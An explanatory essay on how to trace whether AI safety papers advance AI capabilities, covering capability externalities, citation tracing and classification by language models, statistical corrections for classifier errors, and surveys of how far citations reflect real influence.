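# Tracing how AI safety papers are adopted into capability research and products

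## What would it mean for a safety paper to have advanced AI capabilities?

AI safety research tries to make AI systems less likely to cause harm, but some of it also makes them more capable. A training method designed to stop a model from giving harmful answers may also make the model more useful at other tasks, and a study of how a model works inside may help other engineers build a stronger one. Researchers disagree about how large this side effect is and whether anyone should choose projects with it in mind. Part of that disagreement is about facts, some of which can be traced through citations, companies' descriptions of how they trained their systems, and researchers themselves, who can often say where they got an idea.

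### Safety research and capability research

Capability research and safety research are easy to tell apart in a one-sentence definition: capability research aims at stronger models and better ways of building them, while safety research aims to lower the chance that such models do harm. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) uses this distinction to ask who should pay for the computing power that safety research needs. In its reference case, 50 percent of computing power goes to capability research, 5 percent to safety research and the rest to customers.

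The distinction between safety and capability research is less clear in actual projects. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) describes technical safety research as work on "making AI more trustworthy rather than merely more powerful". Because of the word "merely", this description includes work that makes AI both more trustworthy and more powerful.

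Nor is there one agreed list of safety research areas. Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, a guide for researchers who want to reduce the risk of an AI catastrophe, divide the field into four:

- Robustness research helps systems to withstand attacks and unusual situations.
- Monitoring research identifies hazards, such as malicious use or hidden functions in a model.
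- Alignment research makes the model itself less hazardous, for instance less dishonest or less inclined to seek power.
- Systemic safety research reduces risks in the surroundings, such as weak computer security.

Bengio and colleagues instead organise their agenda mostly by stage: assessing risks, developing the system, controlling it after release, and preparing society for failures. A third scheme groups papers by topic. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva and Oduro (2026) used language models to sort 69,290 papers that ten leading conferences accepted between 2020 and 2025, and counted 2,182 as safety papers. The largest topics were interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model (761 papers); red-teaming, which means attacking a model to find its failures (422); and alignment training, which teaches a model to behave as intended (398).

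Those counts depend on how "safety paper" is defined. Silva and Oduro deliberately chose a narrow definition that covers highly capable systems and excludes general gains in reliability. They note that another classification of overlapping conferences includes robustness and explainability in safety. A paper on making an image classifier resistant to noise would therefore be a safety paper only under the other classification. Anyone studying what safety papers did for capabilities has to fix the definition first, because someone who chose it afterwards could relabel every safety paper that advanced capabilities as a capability paper and conclude that safety research had no side effects. Here a safety paper is one whose stated main aim is to make AI systems safer, and a capability paper is one whose main result is a more able, cheaper or faster system.

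### Capability externalities

Hendrycks and Mazeika call this side effect a capability externality. In their example, a researcher starts from model A and wants a better score on some measure of safety. The researcher might produce model B, which improves on A only in safety, or model C, which is safer by that measure but also more capable in general, with higher accuracy on typical tasks and better reasoning and sequential decision-making. The general improvement in model C is a capability externality. More broadly, the term means the effect of a piece of safety research on how capable AI systems become.

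Hendrycks and Mazeika argue that a more intelligent model can avoid some failures but can also do more damage, so model C's overall effect on safety is unclear, whereas model B is more plainly an improvement. Truthfulness is one of their examples of a goal that mixes safety with capabilities. Making a model more truthful can mean making it more accurate, better calibrated (its confidence matches how often it is right) or more honest. Accuracy is a general capability, so they advise safety researchers to work on calibration and honesty. They see the same problem in learning from user preferences, as in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), because users prefer smarter models.

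Their remedy is to improve safety relative to general capabilities, which they call improving the safety-capabilities ratio. One example is anomaly detection, the task of noticing inputs unlike anything in the training data. Models that classify ordinary images more accurately also tend to be better at spotting anomalies. A method therefore adds more safety than ordinary progress would have brought only if it improves anomaly detection by more than its effect on classification accuracy would predict.

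The ratio of safety benefit to capability externality, taken literally, is a poor way to choose projects. A project with a tiny safety benefit and no externality has an infinite ratio, so it ranks above one with ten times the benefit and a slight externality. Subtracting the harm of the externality from the benefit avoids this problem, but requires knowing the externality's size as well as its sign.

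The need to estimate the size of these effects is also the reason to rank whole research areas. Funders and new researchers usually pick an area before they pick a project. If work in one area speeds up AI development much more than work in another, it leaves less time to solve the remaining safety problems. Hendrycks and Mazeika argue that safety researchers can leave capability gains to the rest of the field, which already gives them plenty of attention, and still find many tractable problems. An online project proposal, *Considerations for trading off capabilities and safety impacts of AI research*, reports a nearly opposite consensus among people who work on safety, that they need not worry much because someone else would probably do the same work within about six months. Its author mostly agrees, but still gives the matter some thought. The two positions rest on different guesses about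 the size of the effect. If the guesses behind a ranking are wrong, people who avoid an area because of it also give up the safety results they would have found there.

A safety paper can also advance capabilities indirectly, through revenue. Bengio and colleagues write that worries about reliability and security are leading bottlenecks to the adoption of AI agents (systems that act with little supervision), so progress on them enables innovation as much as it protects people. Safer products sell better, and the revenue funds more research. A trace that follows techniques from papers into systems omits this effect, so it understates how much safety papers contribute to capabilities.

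### Before, alongside and after the work

Researchers can forecast a paper's capability externality before the paper has had any effect. Hendrycks and Mazeika designed a questionnaire for this, the x-risk sheet, in which authors name, among other things, a way their paper hastens general capabilities. They filled it in for five existing papers as examples. One of these introduced Jiminy Cricket, a set of 25 text adventure games with notes on the morality of the player's actions. To run the experiments in reasonable time, its developers had modified a software library so that a language model produced text more efficiently. Hendrycks and Mazeika listed this as a contribution to capability research, but judged that "the marginal impact was low" because other tools already gave similar speedups. In the sheet for a paper on training anomaly detectors, they wrote that such work might one day improve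 active learning, in which a model helps select the examples it learns from, but that there had been little crossover so far.

Such forecasts take little effort, and authors make them while they can still change their plans. But they are judging their own work and guessing what other people will do with it.

Running benchmarks alongside the work replaces some of the guesswork about a paper's effect on capabilities with measurement. Hendrycks and Mazeika ask researchers to report how much a new method improves its safety goal and how much it changes scores that track general capability, such as accuracy on ImageNet, a standard image recognition test. *Safetywashing*, a later benchmark study, compared safety and capability scores across many models. Benchmark results for a new method are available when the paper is published, but they cover only the version the researchers tested, and an interpretability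 paper that trains no new model may have nothing to test.

A benchmark test of a safety paper can miss capability gains from later work. One example is adversarial training, which trains a model on inputs that an attacker has altered to fool it. In the best-known paper on it, the method lowered accuracy on ordinary images and raised training costs, so the test would have shown a negative capability externality. Other researchers later found that forms of adversarial training improved the performance of language models. Hendrycks and Mazeika mention this finding on their sheet for the original paper but do not count it, since it was not part of that paper.

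Ex post measurement has to count what other people did with a paper after it was published. This is the slowest of the three approaches. Its results come too late to influence the paper itself and can only inform later choices in the same area, provided that the area's past is a fair guide to its future.

### Four links from a paper to a gain

Suppose that a safety paper appears, and some years later another team builds a stronger AI system. Four things must be true before one can say that the paper advanced capabilities through that system:

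1. The team knew of the paper, directly or through other work.
2. The team used a method, result or idea from it, and did more than mention it.
3. That use made the system more able, cheaper or faster.
4. Without the paper, the gain would have come later or not at all.

The last condition concerns the paper's counterfactual effect, which is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the paper. This effect is best stated as time gained, because someone else could have discovered most ideas in a crowded field. The six-month argument above and the remark about similar speedups on the Jiminy Cricket sheet are both claims about this effect. Neither shows that it was zero, because getting something six months early is still an effect, whose value has to be estimated.

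The published record may make papers look more indispensable than they were. *Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) searched the papers of ICLR, a large machine learning conference, for simultaneous discoveries. It looked for pairs from the same year, with no author in common, that occupied closely matching places in the later literature. Such pairs were much rarer than in a comparable study of physics. The paper suggests that this is because AI researchers post their papers online before formal publication, which turns parallel discoveries into chains of citations. If so, a team that was a month away from the same result would read the online version, cite it and build on it, and the record would not show that the team had nearly reached the result independently.

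### The links as a sum

One can write the capability externality E of a paper as a sum over all later works k:

E = Σₖ u(k) · g(k) · d(k)

The first factor, u(k), is the probability that work k used the paper. It covers the first two links, since a team must know of an idea to use it. The second, g(k), is the capability gain from work k, measured in weeks of progress. A gain of four weeks puts the field where it would otherwise have been four weeks later. The gain can be negative if a safety technique makes a system slower or less accurate. The third, d(k), is the share of the gain that depended on the paper, from 0 to 1. Because the factors are multiplied, a work adds nothing to the sum if any factor is zero, however prominently it cites the paper.

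People already estimate effects on AI progress in weeks, though the unit is rough because AI does not progress at a steady pace. In the discussion under *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, for example, one participant estimated that holding back ChatGPT would have slowed AI development by one to four weeks.

The value of d depends on the period chosen. If a rival team would have published the same idea 26 weeks later, then over two years the paper kept the field ahead for 26 of 104 weeks, which gives an average d of 0.25. Over ten years, the same head start gives 0.05. Both figures assume that the lead disappears when the rival publishes. If the early gain attracted money or people before then, part of the lead would last and d would be higher.

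In a hypothetical example, three later works follow an interpretability paper. The first proposes a new model architecture and explains how it adapts one of the paper's findings. Its d is 0.25 because of the rival team just described. The second introduces a faster way to train models. It is the biggest advance of the three, but it cites the paper only once, in a survey of related work. The third is a company's new model, whose developers publish no citations and few details, so an outsider can do little better than set both u and d to 0.5.

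| Later work | u | g (weeks) | d | Contribution (weeks) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New architecture | 0.9 | 4 | 0.25 | 0.9 |
| Faster training method | 0.1 | 10 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Company's model | 0.5 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Total | | 16 | | 1.6 |

On these numbers, the paper accounts for 1.6 of the 16 weeks. Crediting it with the full gain of every work that cites it would give 14 weeks and leave out the company's model. The total also depends heavily on the counterfactual. If no rival had existed and d for the architecture were 1, E would rise to 4.3 weeks. If the architecture's authors would have had the idea anyway, E would fall to 0.7 weeks.

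Adding the rows can count the same progress twice. If the company built its model on the new architecture, the 2 weeks in its row must include only what the model added beyond that architecture.

### What each kind of evidence can reach

Three kinds of evidence can help fill in such a table. The first is citations in later papers. The second is adoption records, which are documents about released systems, such as technical reports and published code, that show which techniques the developers used. The third is interviews and surveys in which researchers say what influenced them.

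| Link | Citations | Adoption records | Interviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| The team knew of the paper | Yes, if the team published and cited it | Only if the record names the paper | Yes, as far as memory goes |
| The team used it | Sometimes, from the text around the citation | Yes for the technique, often not for its origin | Yes, including unpublished use |
| The use raised capability | Only if the citing paper tested its system with and without the borrowed part | Only if the developer published such a test | As an informed opinion |
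| The gain would have come later or not at all | No, though dates can reveal rivals | No, though records can reveal substitutes | As a judgement about events that never happened |

Citations work best for academic research, where authors are expected to name their sources. Adoption records cover commercial systems, which matter more for what AI can do, but a developer who describes a technique doesn't have to say who invented it. Interviews can supply that missing information, and they are the only one of the three that can reveal the influence of a conversation or a discarded prototype.

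Even a perfect archive would not be enough to establish the fourth link, because nobody can document what would have happened without the paper. Investigators have to infer it from circumstantial evidence, such as a rival's dated draft, a different technique that worked about as well, or an engineer's account of what the team planned to try next.

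## How is a safety paper traced through citations into capability research?

A citation trace starts from a set of safety papers and looks for capability papers that built on them. In the sum above, it helps to fill in u, the probability of use, but not g or d. The procedure has six steps:

1. Choose the starting papers by a fixed rule.
2. Label papers as safety papers, capability papers, both or neither.
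3. Collect the papers that cite the starting papers from an open index.
4. Classify what each citation is for, and keep the use citations.
5. Follow the use citations into a second generation of papers.
6. Correct the results for the age of each paper and the size of the field.

Researchers have carried out most of these steps separately, for other purposes. A brief search found no published study that combines them to trace safety papers into capability papers.

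### Choosing the starting papers

People remember the safety papers that turned out to matter for capabilities, so tracing only those papers would show a large effect even if the typical safety paper had little. Tracing every safety paper from certain years and venues, or a random sample of them, avoids this problem if the list is final before anyone looks at the citations.

The papers also have to be old enough for others to have built on them, which rules out most safety papers. DeepSeek V4 Flash, a language model, classified all 55,794 papers accepted by three leading machine learning conferences (ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS) from 2019 to mid-2026. It labelled 2,328 of them as safety papers. Three quarters of those (1,743) date from 2025 and 2026, and only 114 date from 2019 to 2022. A trace that needs about four years of later literature would therefore start from those 114 papers, with few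 in any one research area.

Conference lists also miss the preprints, reports and blog posts in which much safety work appears. *Does progress in AI safety require progress in AI?*, an analysis on the online forum LessWrong, instead took 521 papers and posts from three annual reviews of technical safety work. It found citation counts for only 409 and left the others blank rather than entering zero. A trace should also leave missing counts blank, because a post that the citation index doesn't cover may still have had readers.

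### Labelling safety and capability papers

Counts of the field go back at least to 2020, when Juric, Sandic and Brcic's *AI safety* found a marked rise in activity from 2015. Later counts are larger, but they differ in what they include. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), which publishes data on research worldwide, trained a machine learning model to find safety articles under a deliberately broad definition. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* reports about 45,000 such articles between 2018 and 2023, though the model sometimes flags articles wrongly. An earlier edition, *The state of global AI safety research*, lists algorithmic fairness, gender bias and data poisoning among the notable clusters.

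In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) searched 102,329 conference papers for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, had a language model check the matches, and kept 6,442 papers. They then used the keywords to classify each paper as safety, ethics or mixed.

| Count | Papers examined | Safety papers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
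| ETO | AI research with English abstracts, 2018–2023 | about 45,000 | about 2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash labels | 55,794 at three conferences, 2019–2026 | 2,328 | 4.2% |
| Silva and Oduro | 69,290 at ten conferences, 2020–2025 | 2,182 | 3.1% |
| Roytburg and Miller | 102,329 at twelve conferences, 2020–2025 | 2,874, plus 609 mixed | 2.8%, or 3.4% with mixed |

The shares differ more than they appear to, because they cover different periods and the field grew quickly. The DeepSeek labels mark 215 of the papers accepted from 2019 to 2023 as safety papers. That is 0.9 percent, less than half of ETO's share for nearly the same years. *Benchmark of Benchmarks* (Chu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) reports a far higher count, with nearly 50,000 safety papers among the more than 250,000 on large language models in the two years after ChatGPT's launch.

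The choice of label can change the result of a trace. A broad label includes tools for explaining or checking ordinary machine learning models, which engineers of all kinds use, so it will probably find more uses in capability papers. A narrow label may exclude the papers that spread furthest. Neither is simply correct, so it is best to run the trace under both and report both results.

Capability papers need a separate label because the "general capabilities" class in the DeepSeek classification is much wider than the definition of a capability paper used here. The classification has only three other classes (safety; truthfulness, reliability and explainability; and ethics and fairness), so general capabilities has to include nearly everything else, including mathematical proofs and models of proteins.

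A paper can be both a safety paper and a capability paper, because the first label depends on its aim and the second on its result. For example, a paper on RLHF may aim at safer behaviour and report a more useful model. Such papers need the label "both", and the trace should include results with and without them. Labellers should not know which safety papers a citing paper cites, because a labeller who expects an effect may be more likely to see a capability result in a paper that cites a safety technique.

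### Collecting the citing papers

An open index such as Semantic Scholar, which covers more than 200 million papers, lists the works that cite a given paper. The best template for the whole procedure is a study of foundation models, which are large pretrained models that others can adapt. In *Science Is Falling Behind the Frontier*, Trišović, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) used Semantic Scholar to find out how far scientists in every field had adopted these models. They took 1,629 models, found 522,248 papers citing them, and extracted 1.4 million in-text citations, each with three sentences of context.

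Missing records in a citation index can make a paper look as if it had no influence. When Trišović and colleagues first retrieved reference lists, 62 percent of the open-access papers seemed to have none, because a fault in the index's software dropped results from large requests. *Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research* could match only 77.1 percent of 36,113 ICLR submissions to a record in Semantic Scholar. Most of the rest were rejected papers that had never appeared as preprints. Citations can also be overcounted, because a paper with both a preprint and a conference version can be counted twice.

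A citation index may list a citing paper without its text, which is needed to tell why the paper cites the work. Trišović and colleagues adjusted for missing texts by giving more weight to the available ones. If 300 papers cite a work in a given year and the text of 200 is available, each of the 200 counts as 1.5 papers. This assumes that researchers use the work as often in closed papers as in open ones. Weighting also can't account for use by companies that publish nothing.

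An AI agent's literature search cannot replace an index. In *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?*, Al Kalbani, Schultz and colleagues (2026) asked five AI tools to find 102 known articles that mention a particular weather pattern, the Spanish plume. The best tool found 42, and the five together found 57. With a university library login, the best tool found 82, so it had missed most of the others because it lacked access. Open preprints are common in AI research and would make the search easier, but a tool's list still doesn't show what is missing.

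### What each citation is for

Citation-purpose classification means reading the sentences around a citation and deciding what the citing authors did with the work. A simple scheme has three classes. Suppose that a safety paper finds that one component of a language model copies earlier text:

- Background: "Several groups have studied the internal workings of language models", with the paper in a list of five.
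- Method used: "We apply their code to locate the copying components in our model."
- Result extended: "Because copying helps the model, we add a layer that does it directly."

The last two are use citations, but they differ in their effect on capabilities. If the authors located the copying components only to describe a finished model, the paper did nothing to make that model stronger. The same is true when a company cites a safety benchmark it used to test a new system. Such cases will be common in a trace of safety papers, because much of what these papers offer is testing. The trace should therefore also record, for every use citation, whether the borrowed item helped to build the system or only to examine it.

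*Can LLMs Predict Citation Intent?* (Koloveas, Chatzopoulos et al., 2025) describes the two most common standard datasets for classifying citations by purpose. SciCite has about 11,000 citations in three classes: background, method, and comparison of results. ACL-ARC has about 2,000 in six classes: background, motivation, uses, extends, compares or contrasts, and future work. ACL-ARC is better for tracing a paper's influence because SciCite has no class for extending a result.

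This reading takes effort, but skipping it changes the count a great deal. Trišović and colleagues found that citation counts overstated the adoption of foundation models by 160 percent, so that for every 100 papers that used a model, about 260 cited it. Citation counts can still put papers in nearly the right order, even when they greatly overstate how often people used each one. In *The backbone of science* (2026), a language model picked out the important sources from the reference lists of papers in five fields, and ranking papers by those citations alone gave much the same order as ranking them by all citations. But a trace needs only the uses in capability papers, and a paper's overall rank does not show those.

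Some citations have no single right label. Simons (2026), in *Scaling In, Not Up?*, returned to a 1975 footnote that credits one author with introducing a distinction and describes two others as having "reiterated" it. The footnote looks like routine attribution, but one of the two, the sociologist Nigel Gilbert, argued in 1977 that it could be a veiled reproach for failing to credit the first author. Simons had GPT-5 classify the footnote 30 times, and the result was "supplementary" every time. When Simons then asked for deeper readings, the wording of the request affected which ones the model produced. A stable label is therefore weak evidence that the label is right. Some of this ambiguity is acceptable in a trace, because it is usually easier to tell whether authors adopted a method than whether they meant to rebuke someone.

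### How accurately language models classify citations

Published tests cover different tasks and use different measures. Precision is the share of items flagged by the classifier that are correct, and recall, or sensitivity, is the share of true items that it flags. F1 combines the two on a scale from 0 to 100. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement.

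*Citing Less Critically* (2026) used a language model to classify citations as supporting, contrasting with or merely mentioning earlier work, and compared its labels with the majority view of three people. Pandey, Kwon and Yu's *MUSES* (2026) trained a small model to recognise passages that describe building on a work's ideas, framing or methods, which is close to the definition of a use citation.

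| Test | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Koloveas and colleagues | Three purposes (SciCite) | F1 of 86.8 |
| Koloveas and colleagues | Six purposes (ACL-ARC) | F1 of 68.5 |
| Trišović and colleagues | Background, use or customisation of an AI model | 4.6% of background sentences wrongly labelled as adoption |
| *Citing Less Critically* | Supporting, contrasting or mentioning | Kappa of 0.60 |
| Pandey and colleagues | Builds on the work or not | Precision 0.63, recall 0.93 |

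Koloveas and colleagues used models small enough to run on a desktop computer, so their scores are a lower bound on what models can do in 2026. Their best model had 14 billion parameters and additional training on each dataset. Without that training, it scored about 80 on SciCite and 62 on ACL-ARC, compared with 89.5 and 76.5 for the best earlier systems they list. In every case, accuracy dropped when the citation categories became finer, and tracing a paper's influence requires fine categories.

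Another part of the experiment by Al Kalbani and colleagues suggests that stronger models do not remove the problem. They gave the full text of all 102 weather articles to three tools, two of them running Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and asked how much each article had to do with the Spanish plume. All three tools identified the 18 articles in which the plume played a substantial part, but they also labelled between 40 and 79 percent of the 84 passing mentions as substantial. Even with the best tool, only about a third of the articles labelled substantial really were. The collection was small and came from another science, and judging an article's subject differs from judging a citation. But the results resemble those of Pandey and colleagues' classifier, which also misses few relevant cases but flags too many irrelevant ones.

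### Two calculations on rare uses

Suppose that 1,200 capability papers each cite a safety paper once, and a careful reader examines 200 of those citations at random. The reader finds that 12 of them, or 6 percent, are use citations, which suggests 72 among the 1,200. Because the sample is small, the 95 percent interval (calculated by Wilson's method, which suits small proportions) is wide, running from about 3.5 to 10 percent, or from 42 to 122 papers. Adjusting for the sixth of the citations already read narrows the range slightly, to about 44 to 117. Halving the width of that range would take roughly 530 readings instead of 200.

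A reader can establish in a few days that a small minority of a paper's citations are uses and that these number in the dozens, but not whether there are 50 or 100.

A language model could read all 1,200 citations, which would remove the sampling error but introduce classification errors. Suppose 5 percent of the citations are true uses, and the model catches 90 percent of them and wrongly flags 5 percent of the rest. These error rates are close to those of the classifiers described above.

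| | True uses | Other citations | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citations | 60 | 1,140 | 1,200 |
| Flagged as uses | 54 | 57 | 111 |
| Not flagged | 6 | 1,083 | 1,089 |

Of the 111 flagged citations, 57 (51 percent) are flagged wrongly. The classifier labels 95 percent of all citations correctly, but its count of uses is nearly twice the true number because citations that aren't uses far outnumber those that are. Trišović and colleagues found the same effect in their data. Without a correction, their classifier would have overstated the adoption of foundation models by 22 percent and customisation, which is rarer, by 124 percent.

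If the error rates are known, a simple formula recovers the true share. Let f be the share of citations that the classifier flags, s its sensitivity and b its false positive rate. The true share p is then

p = (f − b) / (s − b)

Here f is 111/1,200, or 9.25 percent, so p = (0.0925 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05) = 0.05, as it should be. The formula is very sensitive to b, the classifier's false positive rate. If the classifier flags the same 111 citations but b is actually 3 percent, the estimate rises from 60 uses to 86, and if b is 7 percent, it falls to 33. Measuring b to within two percentage points takes about 450 hand-labelled citations that are not uses.

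Trišović and colleagues counted a paper as an adopter if any one of its sentences received that label, so papers that cite a work repeatedly are more likely to be counted wrongly. With an error rate of 4.6 percent per sentence, a paper that mentions a model in ten sentences but never uses it has a 38 percent chance of a false label, if the errors are independent. The researchers therefore estimated a separate correction for each number of citing sentences. They made no correction for missed uses, partly because papers that adopt a model describe doing so in 2.9 sentences on average, and the classifier would have to miss all of them to overlook the paper.

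It is better to use the classifier to narrow the search and have people decide which citations count as uses. In the example, someone who reads the 111 flagged citations finds 54 of the 60 uses, while someone who reads 111 random citations would find five or six. The random sample is still necessary for estimating how common uses are, because the flagged set excludes the six that the classifier missed.

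### The second generation

A safety result may reach capability research through an intermediate paper that improved it or made it practical. To find such cases, the papers that cite the first generation of citing papers must be classified in the same way. ETO puts the average AI article at 16 citations. At that rate, following all 1,200 citing papers would add 19,200 citations to classify, whereas following only the estimated 72 that use the safety work would add about 1,150. Leaving out the rest is also right in principle, because a paper that only mentions the safety work cannot pass its ideas on.

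The intermediate paper can itself be a safety paper, so the trace has to include every citation that shows use, whether the citing paper is labeled safety or capability. Each step also has to involve the same idea. If a capability paper uses a data-cleaning tool from the safety paper and also proposes a new architecture, a later team that adopts only the architecture isn't using the safety paper's work.

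Errors accumulate with each citation step. If 49 percent of flagged citations are right in each generation and nobody checks them, only 24 percent of two-step paths are real. For a path that someone has checked, the probability that the final paper used the idea is the product of the probabilities at each step, so links of 0.9 and 0.5 give 0.45. If two independent paths lead to the same paper, with probabilities of 0.45 and 0.30, the chance that at least one is real is 1 − 0.55 × 0.70, or about 0.62. The paper is then counted once in the sum, with u = 0.62.

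*Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research* traces influence over several generations of papers by a different method. Its main measure uses random walks through the network of citations between ICLR papers to compute two sets of coordinates for each paper, one for the work that led up to it and one for the work that followed. A paper scores highly when the two differ, which suggests that it changed the direction of research. The measure can be computed without anyone reading the papers, and it identifies highly cited papers well. But the walks follow background citations as well as citations from papers that use the cited work, so a high score does not establish that anyone used the paper's methods.

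### Correcting for age and field size

Older papers have had more time to collect citations. *Does progress in AI safety require progress in AI?* adjusts for this by dividing each paper's citations by its age in years, which is simple but assumes that citations arrive at a steady rate. Counting only the uses in each paper's first three years, and excluding papers younger than that, is fairer to both old and new work.

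The field has also grown. ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS accepted 2,701 papers in 2019 and 12,249 in 2025. If 27 of the 2019 papers and 61 of the 2025 papers used a safety paper from 2018, its yearly uses would have more than doubled, but its share would have fallen from 1 percent to 0.5 percent. Dividing the uses by the number of capability papers published in the same period removes the effect of growth.

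Even a corrected rate needs a comparison, because capability researchers use ideas from all over machine learning. The natural control group is non-safety papers from the same year and venue. If capability papers use 6 percent of each group within three years, the safety papers were about as useful to them as ordinary machine learning research. The controls should also resemble the safety papers in other ways. Chu and colleagues compared 31 safety benchmarks with 382 other safety papers, using a citation measure as a stand-in for adoption. Benchmarks by prominent authors, and those with code that ran without changes, scored higher on this measure. A safety paper from a famous laboratory may therefore be used more than its controls for reasons unrelated to its subject.

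These corrections are useful for comparing papers, but the sum for E should use the uncorrected number of uses. If each team saves a week, 61 teams save more time in total than 27, regardless of how much the field has grown.

### What the existing datasets leave out

The large counts of safety papers don't show how capability researchers used them. ETO comes closest, with an average of 28 citations for each of its safety articles, against 16 for AI articles in general. The higher average could reflect a large flow of ideas into capability research, or equally a community whose members mostly cite one another, and ETO's summary doesn't identify the citing authors. The DeepSeek labels for conference papers include no citations, although their compilers suggest analysing citation networks next. Since those labels are public and cover all of three conferences, joining them to Semantic Scholar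 would be an easy way to begin a trace.

Roytburg and Miller's best-known figure is a homophily of 83.1 percent, meaning that about five in six links in their co-authorship network joined authors of the same category, either safety or ethics. Their filtering had already removed capability papers that matched neither category. They chose co-authorship over citations because they considered citations a noisy sign of how researchers receive each other's work. The figure doesn't measure whether safety ideas reach capability research, since people can use a method without writing a paper with its inventor.

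The ICLR study of catalyst papers includes citations and capability work, but it doesn't label safety papers and counts only citations between ICLR papers. It also reports that papers it calls topic initiators preceded a 7.55-fold growth in their topic's share of the conference. Some growth was certain, because the study defines a topic initiator as a paper whose topic at least doubled its share afterwards. The calculation uses only the topic and the year, so every paper on the same topic in the same year qualifies equally. It can show when a topic grew, but not which paper, if any, caused the growth.

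*Does progress in AI safety require progress in AI?* examines nearly the reverse question, whether safety research depends on capable models. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 477 safety works on a four-point scale and rated only 13 of them (2.7 percent) as needing a frontier model for their central result. The analysis does not trace these works into later research, but a similar scale could be used to rate how strongly a capability paper's main result depended on a safety paper.

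*Sci-Reasoning* (2026) traces 3,819 AI papers back to their sources by having GPT-5 read each paper in full and pick the five to ten earlier works that contributed most. Applied to a list of major capability advances, this method would show what share of their main sources were safety papers, which tracing citations forward from a safety paper cannot. One weakness is that GPT-5 must name at least five sources, even for a paper with only two real predecessors. The method also depends on what authors chose to cite, so neither a backward nor a forward trace would find an idea from a safety paper that nobody credited.

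## How often does a citation reflect real influence?

Classifying citations by purpose shows how authors describe a source, which may differ from how much it influenced them. A team may call a paper the basis of its method despite having found it after finishing the work, or give a single line to the paper that started the project. Several research groups have therefore surveyed the people who made the citations. The largest surveys cover patents and sciences other than AI, so their numbers are only a rough guide to machine learning, but their methods transfer well.

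### What citing authors report

*How status of research papers affects the way they are read* (Teplitskiy, Duede and colleagues, 2022) reports the largest of these surveys. In early 2018 the researchers emailed 63,049 corresponding authors of papers published in 2015 and asked each about two references in their paper. They got usable answers from 9,380 authors, covering 17,154 references in 15 fields. To include both obscure and famous work, they drew cited papers from every percentile of the citation ranking in each field.

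The main question was how much the reference had influenced the research choices in the author's paper. There were five possible answers:

| Answer | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 1. Very minor | The paper would have been very similar without it |
| 2. Minor | It influenced a small part, such as a sentence in the discussion |
| 3. Moderate | It influenced an important part, such as an additional analysis |
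| 4. Major | It influenced a core part, such as the choice of theory or method |
| 5. Very major | It motivated the entire project |

Authors gave 54 percent of references one of the two lowest influence ratings and 17.6 percent one of the two highest. These shares don't describe citations in general, because the sample gives obscure papers far more weight than real reference lists do, and citations of famous papers are more likely to reflect influence. The estimated chance of a major or very major influence was 6.2 percent for a reference cited once, 15.6 percent for one cited 1,000 times and 20.6 percent for one cited 10,000 times. These estimates compare references rated by the same author, so differences in how generously authors rate don't explain the increase. In many fields the chance hardly changed between 0 and 100 citations, a range that includes most papers.

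In an experiment within the survey, a random 15 percent of authors saw how often others had cited the reference, and how it ranked in its field, before they rated its quality. For papers in the bottom half of the ranking, this information lowered ratings of overall quality by about 3 percentile points and of generalizability by about 5. For papers in the top half, it made no substantial difference. Teplitskiy and colleagues think the effect is larger on new readers, since these authors had already cited the papers and many probably knew how prominent the papers were.

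The experiment shows that citation counts change opinions of a paper, but not that they increase its influence. The evidence for an effect on influence is correlational. Authors had discovered highly cited papers earlier in their projects and knew their contents better, but the same pattern would appear if highly cited papers were better papers. Seeing the counts did not measurably change how much influence authors reported, which suggests that they weren't simply rating famous papers as more influential.

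The 15 fields included electrical engineering and telecommunications but not computer science. In a much smaller survey, reported in *Measuring academic influence*, Zhu, Turney and colleagues (2015) asked 40 volunteers, 30 of them computer scientists, to pick out the essential references in 100 of their own papers, meaning those without which the work would not have been possible. The volunteers chose 322 of 3,143 references, or about 3 of the 31 in an average paper. However, they had read on the form that most papers rest on one to four essential references, which may partly explain the result.

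Zhu and colleagues then tried to predict the authors' choices from the text. The best single clue was how many times the paper mentioned a reference. A reference's total citation count was barely better than guessing. Their best model, which combined four clues, found 48 percent of the essential references, and 43 percent of the references it picked were essential. A modern language model reading the whole paper might do better.

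### The placebo patents

Ratings of influence are hard to interpret without a baseline, because some people will give a middling answer about any work in their field. Jaffe, Trajtenberg and Fogarty (2000), in *The Meaning of Patent Citations*, added a placebo to their survey for this reason. Patents cite relevant earlier patents, much as papers cite references, and economists use these citations to follow knowledge from one firm to another. The researchers asked inventors with patents granted in 1993 about three earlier patents. The inventor's patent cited two of them but not the third, the placebo, which matched one of the cited patents in technology class and grant year. The questionnaire presented all three as cited, and several inventors replied that the placebo was a mistake.

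Jaffe and colleagues also asked inventors of the cited patents whether the later inventor had known of their work. They expected citing inventors to understate how much they had drawn on earlier work and cited inventors to overstate their influence, so that the truth would lie between the two sets of answers. They mailed 1,306 questionnaires and received 166 replies from citing inventors and 214 from cited inventors, a response rate of about 37 percent after allowing for undelivered letters.

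| Answers from citing inventors | Cited patents | Placebos |
|---|---|---|
| Familiarity at the low end of the scale | Just under half | Over 80% |
| Relatedness of 5 or more (scale from 2 to 10) | 50% | 10% |
| Average spillover score (scale from 0 to 8) | 2.21 | 0.53 |

The spillover score combines inventors' answers about how familiar they were with the earlier work, when and how they learned of it, and what they took from it. Cited patents scored about four times as high as placebos on average, so citations do carry information, but about half of the cited patents were indistinguishable from placebos. Inventors had learned of only 38 percent of the cited inventions before or while developing their own. They learned of about a third when their own work was essentially complete, often while applying for the patent, and of most of the rest when they received the questionnaire.

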